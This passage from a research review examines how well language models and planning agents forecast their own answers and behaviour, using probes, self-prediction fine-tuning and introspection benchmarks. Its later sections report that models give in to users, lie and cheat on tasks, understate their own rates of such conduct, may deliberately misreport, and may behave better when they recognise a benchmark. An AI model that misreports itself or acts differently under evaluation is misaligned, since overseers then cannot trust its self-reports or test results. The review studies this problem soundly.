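But Han and colleagues found the opposite with another model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions. At points where the next option the model mentioned wasn't its final answer, the probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points above its baseline, and the probe for the next option was 23 points above its own. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe for the final answer was 40 points above its baseline.

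This probe also seemed to predict the model's answers rather than solve the questions itself. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. A probe that had learned the answers to MMLU questions would have predicted the correct answer more often than the model's wrong one.

The two experiments used different models, questions, probes and positions in the text, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference. An attempt to separate them failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. Han and colleagues also failed to reproduce early reading with a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, versus 26.7% for always naming the most common answer letter. That probe used only 64 tokens at a time,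 which made it weaker than the one in *Reasoning Theater*. Together, the results support early forecasts when fairly capable models answer easy multiple-choice questions, but they don't show that models in general decide first and reason afterwards.

### Can the model use what the probe finds?

Researchers train probes from outside the model, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model can use the same information. The next section covers whether a model can state such a forecast when asked, but two other kinds of evidence are relevant to whether it can use the information.

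First, when DeepSeek-R1 is interrupted early and forced to answer, and it correctly forecasts its own conclusion, the information is clearly available for answering. For the smaller versions of the model, however, the probe improved during the reasoning while the forced answers didn't. Either these models' activations contained an answer that the models couldn't yet use, or the interruption was so unlike their training that it disrupted them.

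The second kind of evidence comes from changing the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed them along the direction their probe used to predict tool calls. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. In those cases, the model was probably using the information the probe read, without mentioning it in the text.

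Han and colleagues tried a similar intervention on final answers, and it changed none of 400. They drew no conclusion from this because they couldn't show that their method could change any answer. In a further, exploratory test, they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with the activations just before another's. The model then wrote the second name 70% of the time, but its final answer hardly ever changed. This fits the idea that the probe had found the next word instead of a decision.

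A designer can also make a forecast available by connecting the probe to the system, as early stopping does. The forecast then ends the deliberation, so the model never processes it. If the designer instead inserted the forecast into the text and let the model continue, the forecast would have to account for its own effect on the model, like any forecast that an agent learns before it acts.

### Plans as forecasts of later actions

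Some agents forecast their own behavior as a normal part of planning. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how useful these forecasts are. Their agents played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck permanently by pushing one into a corner. They trained a predictor for each agent to forecast the agent's next five actions, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right.

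Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out actions in a learned model of the game. A third, DRC, has no such model but behaves as though it plans, and the fourth, IMPALA, doesn't appear to plan. The predictor always received the current position and action. In some tests, it also received the agent's plans or, for DRC and IMPALA, the activations of the agent's network.

With 50,000 training examples, access to MuZero's plan raised the predictor's accuracy from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately, and Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether the activations contained plans or just an easier description of the position.

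MuZero already makes a plan to choose its current action, so using that plan to forecast its later actions takes little extra computation. The forecast isn't perfect, because MuZero searches again at every step and may find something better. Similarly, a person's planned route is a good guide to where she will turn until she comes to a closed road.

Chung and colleagues compared forecasting from an agent's plans with simulating the agent in a learned model of the game and observing what it does. With a perfect model, simulation would give the exact distribution of future actions. But simulating an agent that plans means repeating its planning at every imagined step, so it saves little or no computation. Simulation also depends more on the quality of the model. When the researchers deliberately made the model inaccurate, action forecasts from plans held up better than those from simulations.

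They also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen square within five moves. Explicit plans helped predict this too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't. The square had no effect on the reward, so these agents may have had no reason to represent it. An agent's internal forecasts may cover only what matters for its own choices.

### Training a network to predict itself

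Instead of looking for forecasts in a finished network, one can train a network to make them. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave networks an extra task of this kind. Each network classified handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and also had to output a prediction of some of its own activations. Training minimised the combined error

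L = w_c × L_c + (w_s / n) × (â − a)²

where L_c is the classification error, a is the list of n activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. The squared difference is summed over all the activations.

Both â and a depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second part of this error by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the second effect and found signs of it. In networks with the extra task, the final layer's weights were less spread out, and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses was lower. Both reductions generally grew with the importance of self-prediction.

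Accuracy on the digits barely changed in most cases. But when self-prediction had a very large weight, the smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly, because training put too much emphasis on making them predictable.

An obvious criticism is that the networks may just learn to copy activations. In the digit networks, the final layer has to predict the hidden layer's activations, which it also receives as input. It can predict them perfectly by passing them through unchanged, which requires no knowledge of how the network works. Members of the team have replied that the final layer moved towards an exact copy during training but generally didn't reach one. In the photograph networks, the target also included activations from before the hidden layer, which the final layer doesn't receive directly.

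Once the final layer copies its input exactly, the error is zero whatever the activations are, so training no longer pushes them to become simpler. Any pressure to simplify them must therefore come from imperfect copying.

Alternatively, the network may reduce its prediction error just by making its activations smaller. If they all shrink to a tenth of their size, the squared error falls to a hundredth, even if the predictions are no better in relative terms. The results are some evidence against this being the whole explanation, because the final layer would normally need larger weights to classify the digits as confidently from smaller activations, but its weights became less spread out. To measure real improvement, one would have to compare the error with how much the activations vary, just as one compares a yes-or-no forecast with a baseline.

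Even a perfect prediction of this kind wouldn't save computation, because the network has already calculated the activations by the time it predicts them. To save computation, early layers would have to predict what later layers will produce, which is closer to what LayerSkip trains them to do. Premakumar and colleagues' result is relevant to that aim because it suggests that training a network to predict itself can change the network as well as the forecast, making its computation easier to predict.

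## How well language models predict what they will say and do

It is simpler to ask a language model for a forecast than to read one from its activations with a probe, which is only sometimes possible. In the standard test, researchers show the model a prompt and ask for some property of the reply it would give. They then give it the same prompt in a separate conversation, where it can't see its forecast, and check the actual reply. For example, they might ask what the second letter of the model's answer would be if it had to continue the list "lion, tiger, bear". If the model forecasts "o" and then answers "wolf", the forecast is correct.

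### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues made this test well known with *Looking Inward* (2024). Their models showed little ability to predict themselves before fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The researchers trained each model on properties of its own earlier replies, then tested it on kinds of prompts that the training hadn't included. For some properties, even the fine-tuned models did no better than always guessing the most common value.

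A model could do well on this test by learning its general habits from the examples, which an outsider could learn too. To test for this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. Meta's Llama 70B forecast its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on Llama's replies, forecast the same replies correctly only 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more training examples didn't improve its forecasts. Llama's advantage of about 17 percentage points is evidence of privileged access, an agent's ability to predict itself better than an outsider who has the same behavioural data.

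One flaw is that the researchers also asked GPT-4o about "your" reply, although the correct answers described Llama. They assumed that enough training would make the wording irrelevant but hadn't tested this.

Researchers tested whether a model that predicts its own behaviour might only be remembering its past replies. They took a model that had learned to predict itself and trained it to reply differently to ordinary prompts, without giving it any new examples of forecasts. Its forecasts then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its old replies, its forecasts should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

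Models did not predict themselves better than an outsider could on every task. Llama 70B learned to forecast whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway its answer, with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%, but it was no better at this than an outsider. Models did poorly at forecasting a property of a long reply.

### Short replies, long replies and the cost ratio

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes these forecasts by simulating itself. In a single pass through its layers, it would work out its reply and then extract the property. This is harder than replying. If a model has 80 layers, it can use all of them to produce the word "wolf". To forecast the second letter, it might have to compute "wolf" by layer 60 and use the last 20 layers to find the "o". GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own replies fairly well, but it had trouble naming a property of a reply it hadn't written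 out.

How much computation a forecast takes relative to the reply depends on the reply's length. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the question about the hypothetical reply adds 30. At one pass per token, the forecast takes about 130 passes. A one-token reply takes only 100, because the pass over the prompt's last token produces it. The forecast therefore takes about 1.3 times as much computation as the reply. Letting the model reply is also more accurate than a forecast that is right 48.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues were testing for privileged access, not trying to save computation, so this doesn't count against their result.

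The forecast saves computation only when the reply is longer than about 30 tokens. For a reply of 10,000 tokens, the forecast takes about 1.3% of the computation needed to write the reply, close to the 1% in the running example. But the model writes that reply in 10,000 successive passes, each dependent on the tokens before it, and a single pass can't simulate them all. To forecast such a long reply, the model needs a shortcut, such as a strong habit or an early leaning towards one answer. Self-simulation in a single pass therefore works best for very short replies, where it saves no computation.

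### Privileged access or similarity?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers a different explanation for results like Llama's. Similar models predict each other well, and a model is most similar to itself. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly only because the two models are so different.

Song and colleagues studied 21 open models to separate similarity from privileged access. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers that training started from. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The other uses the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has privileged access, its answers should match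 its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

They found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs that caused the most disagreement, the correlation between answers and probabilities was never above 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but after the researchers controlled for similarity, the answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. A second experiment, on which word best continues a text, gave the same result.

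This doesn't refute *Looking Inward*, because these models had no training in self-prediction. The questions were also about English, not the model. If a model assigns a higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence, it should still answer that the grammatical one is better, but that correct answer would count as a failure of introspection. The objection about similarity is still a good one. A stricter version of the Llama experiment would use a model nearly identical to Llama as the outsider.

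Lindsey (2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) concludes that models predict themselves better than other models can, because a model has access to the abstractions it has learned. Lindsey regards this as self-modelling, not as evidence that a model is aware of its own processing. Lindsey reserves "introspection" for reports on internal states and tests for it by inserting the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a running model. When the pattern was inserted at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected it and named the concept about 20% of the time.

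This distinction matters less for forecasting than for debates about machine minds. If Llama forecasts its reply by starting to compute it, the forecast is useful whether or not Llama is aware of this. A nearly identical model might forecast the reply equally well, but most people who want to predict a model don't have one.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a system introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same computation or less. One test used temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Earlier work had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its own temperature. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), another model that sees the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature just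 as accurately. When the prompt asks for a "crazy" sentence, the model that wrote it generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting is.

Two tests from 2026 gave conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models predict what another model would do next, using explanations of that model's answers. The model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Part of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage.

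*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. The training improved their judgements substantially, but each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Perhaps a model starts out better at predicting itself, but another model can catch up by studying enough of its behaviour. That would reconcile these two results, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o, even after training on Llama's replies, still predicted Llama less well than Llama predicted itself.

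### Baselines and random replies

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark with nine kinds of questions, such as whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer. It defines "skill" as each score minus a baseline.

Skill, the model's score minus the baseline, shows whether a forecast beats the baseline, but not how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1 it closes. A model that scores 0.98 against a baseline of 0.95 has a skill of 0.03 and closes 60% of that gap. A model that scores 0.65 against a baseline of 0.50 has a skill of 0.15 but closes only 30%.

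Current models showed some skill on this benchmark but made simple mistakes. In one test, Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had forecast that their answer wouldn't change.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to forecast how often its solution to a programming problem would call at least one function from a list of built-in functions. It predicted 92%, reasoning that most solutions would use max(). Only one of its five solutions called any function on the list. If the true rate were 92%, a result that low would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of five solutions. The model seems to have forecast what a typical programmer would write instead of its own code.

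Random sampling also limits how accurate a forecast can be. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time. The best single forecast, "yes", is right only 70% of the time. If the model's forecast is sampled separately with the same probabilities as its answer, the two match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully remove the randomness, because commercial models' replies can still vary slightly between runs. A fair test has to sample many replies and compare the forecast with how often each answer occurs.

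### Forecasting a decision before reasoning about it

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested models without any fine-tuning and required them to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. In one task, models forecast the kth word of their reply to a prompt, for k from 1 to 10, with accuracy ranging from 38.2% to 60.4%. The models also forecast one another on a range of tasks. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This comparison doesn't control for similarity, so it is open to the same objection as the Llama experiment.

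In another of their tasks, which is closer to the running example, a model faces an ethical dilemma with two options, A and B. The researchers let it reason at length ten times and averaged the final probabilities it gave each option. They also asked it to respond without reasoning, once with a "gut" answer to the dilemma and once with a forecast of what it would choose after reasoning. Either quick answer takes only a small fraction of the computation that long reasoning takes.

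Naphade and colleagues compared the answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another and is zero if they are the same. GPT-5.2's forecast was much closer than its gut answer to the probabilities it reached by reasoning. The researchers consider this definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour.

The result may also arise simply because asking for a forecast makes the model less confident, since this measure heavily penalises overconfidence. Suppose that reasoning leads to A with probability 0.7, and the gut answer gives A a probability of 0.99. The divergence is then 0.78. A constant forecast of 50% has a divergence of only 0.08, even though it uses no information about the model or the dilemma. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing the model's forecasts with a constant forecast, or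 with gut answers adjusted to be less extreme.

The researchers also looked for a mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When it made a forecast, one of its late layers spread its attention over more of the dilemma's text. Copying this attention pattern into the run that produced the gut answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. They conjecture that a broader reading leads to a more careful analysis, as written reasoning would. If so, asking for a forecast improves the model's quick thinking, and the forecast may not draw on any information about what the model will later do.

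If a coherent agent trusted its later reasoning, its quick answer would match its forecast of the answer it would reach after thinking. By van Fraassen's reflection principle, an agent that expects to give A a probability of 0.7 after thinking should give it 0.7 now. A gap between the quick answer and the forecast therefore means that the model either doesn't treat its later reasoning as reliable or doesn't use all the information it has when it answers quickly.

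### Conduct across many situations

People often want to know how a model will behave in general, such as how often it will lie under pressure, and not just what a single reply will be like. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such forecasts on nine benchmarks, covering behaviour such as giving in to users, lying, cheating on tasks and breaking company policies. They studied twelve models, three of which were versions of others in the group with reasoning switched on.

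Each benchmark has many conditions. In the benchmark on giving in to users, each condition is a school or university subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user objected. They then calculated the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts track the differences between conditions perfectly, and 0 means they don't track them at all.

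| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown that record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
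| Average of what other models forecast about themselves from the questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' descriptions of themselves contained almost no information about where they would behave badly. The test questions helped, but they helped just as much when the researchers asked about AI agents in general rather than about the models themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model has a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, but very little knowledge of itself.

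The figure of 0.35 slightly overstates the case. An average of several forecasts is usually more accurate than a single one because the errors partly cancel out, so the other models' averaged forecasts would have an advantage even if each model knew something about itself. A fairer comparison is whether each model's forecasts fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. They correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, a difference of only 0.02.

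Self-knowledge could help a model predict its results more on some benchmarks than on others. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in their test accuracy is specific to one model. On benchmarks where models act as customer-service agents, the figure is up to about 97%. Self-knowledge could have helped much more there, but the models' forecasts were still poor. This may be partly because the models saw only the opening of each task, and long interactions are hard to predict.

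Models consistently forecast rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Forecasts of how often a model will give in to users can be useless, whether the model is asked about itself or about AI assistants in general. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% to both questions in one condition, and 0% for itself in every other condition.

Frontier models didn't clearly predict themselves better than smaller models did. On the four benchmarks where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, frontier models' descriptions of themselves scored 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17). Letting the models reason first improved the forecasts from test questions for two of three frontier models, but it improved their forecasts about AI agents in general by a similar amount.

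These results are consistent with *Looking Inward*, which tested predictions about replies to single prompts. A model computes its reply to a prompt in the same kind of forward pass that produces the forecast, so training can connect the two. But the rate at which a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations isn't computed in any single pass. To predict that rate accurately, the model would need a record of its behaviour, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

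### Training that changes what it describes

Fine-tuning a model on such a record can change the behaviour it is learning to forecast, much as an agent may act differently after learning a forecast of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each of four models on its own measured behaviour. The models learned to forecast the behaviour in the training data, but their behaviour also changed, so the forecasts partly described the models as they had been before training. The gains didn't transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

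Suppose that after training, a model's yes-or-no forecasts match its old behaviour 80% of the time, but training has also reversed 15% of its answers, regardless of whether the forecasts were right. The forecasts then match its new behaviour only 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the time. Measuring the new behaviour and retraining might close the gap, but each round can change the behaviour again.

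Zeng and colleagues mostly accepted this inaccuracy. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct forecasts, and used records from before the training because they expected the training to change behaviour only slightly. Self-prediction improved overall in three families of models, and improved somewhat on kinds of questions the training hadn't covered. But the gains didn't consistently depend on a model's access to itself.

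*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) avoids outdated records. Proprioception is the human sense of where one's limbs are. Geiping trained models to report facts about their own computation, such as how uncertain they were about the next word, or the layer at which their top choice for it stopped changing. Some questions were about routing. In many recent models, each layer sends a token to only a few of its sub-networks, called experts. A model might be asked which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time.

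The training program read each correct answer from the same pass in which the model processed the question, so the answer always described the current model. Models learned most of these reports without losing their general abilities. Where training had changed the correct answer, they mostly gave the new one. They failed to learn to report what share of the routing went to the leading expert. When tiny rounding differences decided between two experts, a model could usually name one of the two but could only guess which was chosen.

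This is good evidence that a network can learn to report some of its internal states. But the reports describe finished computation, so they aren't forecasts and don't save any of it. A similar method could train a model to forecast the conclusion it will reach after long reasoning, but the model would have to complete that reasoning to produce each training example, and each update to the model could make earlier examples outdated.

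### Relying on a model's account of itself

Developers can't test every situation in which people will use a model. They can ask the model what it would do, but on current evidence, an answer such as "I would not do that" should give them little reassurance. Such answers mostly reflect how AI assistants in general tend to behave, with a bias in the model's favour, so developers can't rely on them to find the situations in which that particular model will behave badly.

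When direct tests are impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking what AI agents in general would do, which gives about the same information as asking the model about itself, with less bias. Both have a serious weakness, because they assume that the model is typical. Suppose eleven of twelve models never leak confidential data and the twelfth leaks it in 20% of cases. The other models' behaviour, and any general theory based on it, would suggest that the twelfth is safe too. A model's own account would be most valuable when the model is unusual, but so far these accounts contain little that is specific to the model giving them.

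A model might also know more than it reports. The researchers changed the models' incentives to be accurate, but this couldn't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting. Models may also have recognised the public benchmarks and behaved better than they would in real use.

Self-reports are more useful for narrow questions that someone can check. If a model forecasts whether a change to a prompt will alter its answer, a developer can run a sample of the cases to measure how accurate the forecasts are. The result applies only to that model and task, and the developer needs to check it again after further training.

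### Measuring accuracy against computation

In most of these studies, the model gives a short answer with little or no reasoning, so they don't show how accuracy grows as a model uses more computation on the forecast. An experiment could measure this with, for example, 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which a model typically writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers would run each question 20 times to find how often the model reaches each answer. In new conversations, they would let the model think for 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens before predicting its answer. The forecasts would then use 0.1% to 100% as many tokens as the full reasoning, not counting the tokens the model reads.

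Each budget would need three comparisons:

- always naming the model's most common answer
- the answer that the model itself gives to the question with the same budget
- the forecast of a near-twin with the same budget and the same examples of the model's behaviour

The first comparison shows whether the forecast contains any information about individual questions. The second shows whether asking for a forecast adds anything beyond what the model learns by thinking briefly about the question, and the third tests for privileged access. The score should also account for randomness in the model's answers. If the model reaches its more common answer in 80% of runs on average, no forecast can be right more than 80% of the time.

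The experiment should report results separately for questions on which long reasoning usually reverses the model's first answer. On the other questions, the first answer is already a good forecast of the final one, so correct predictions there would be little evidence of self-prediction, even if overall accuracy were high.
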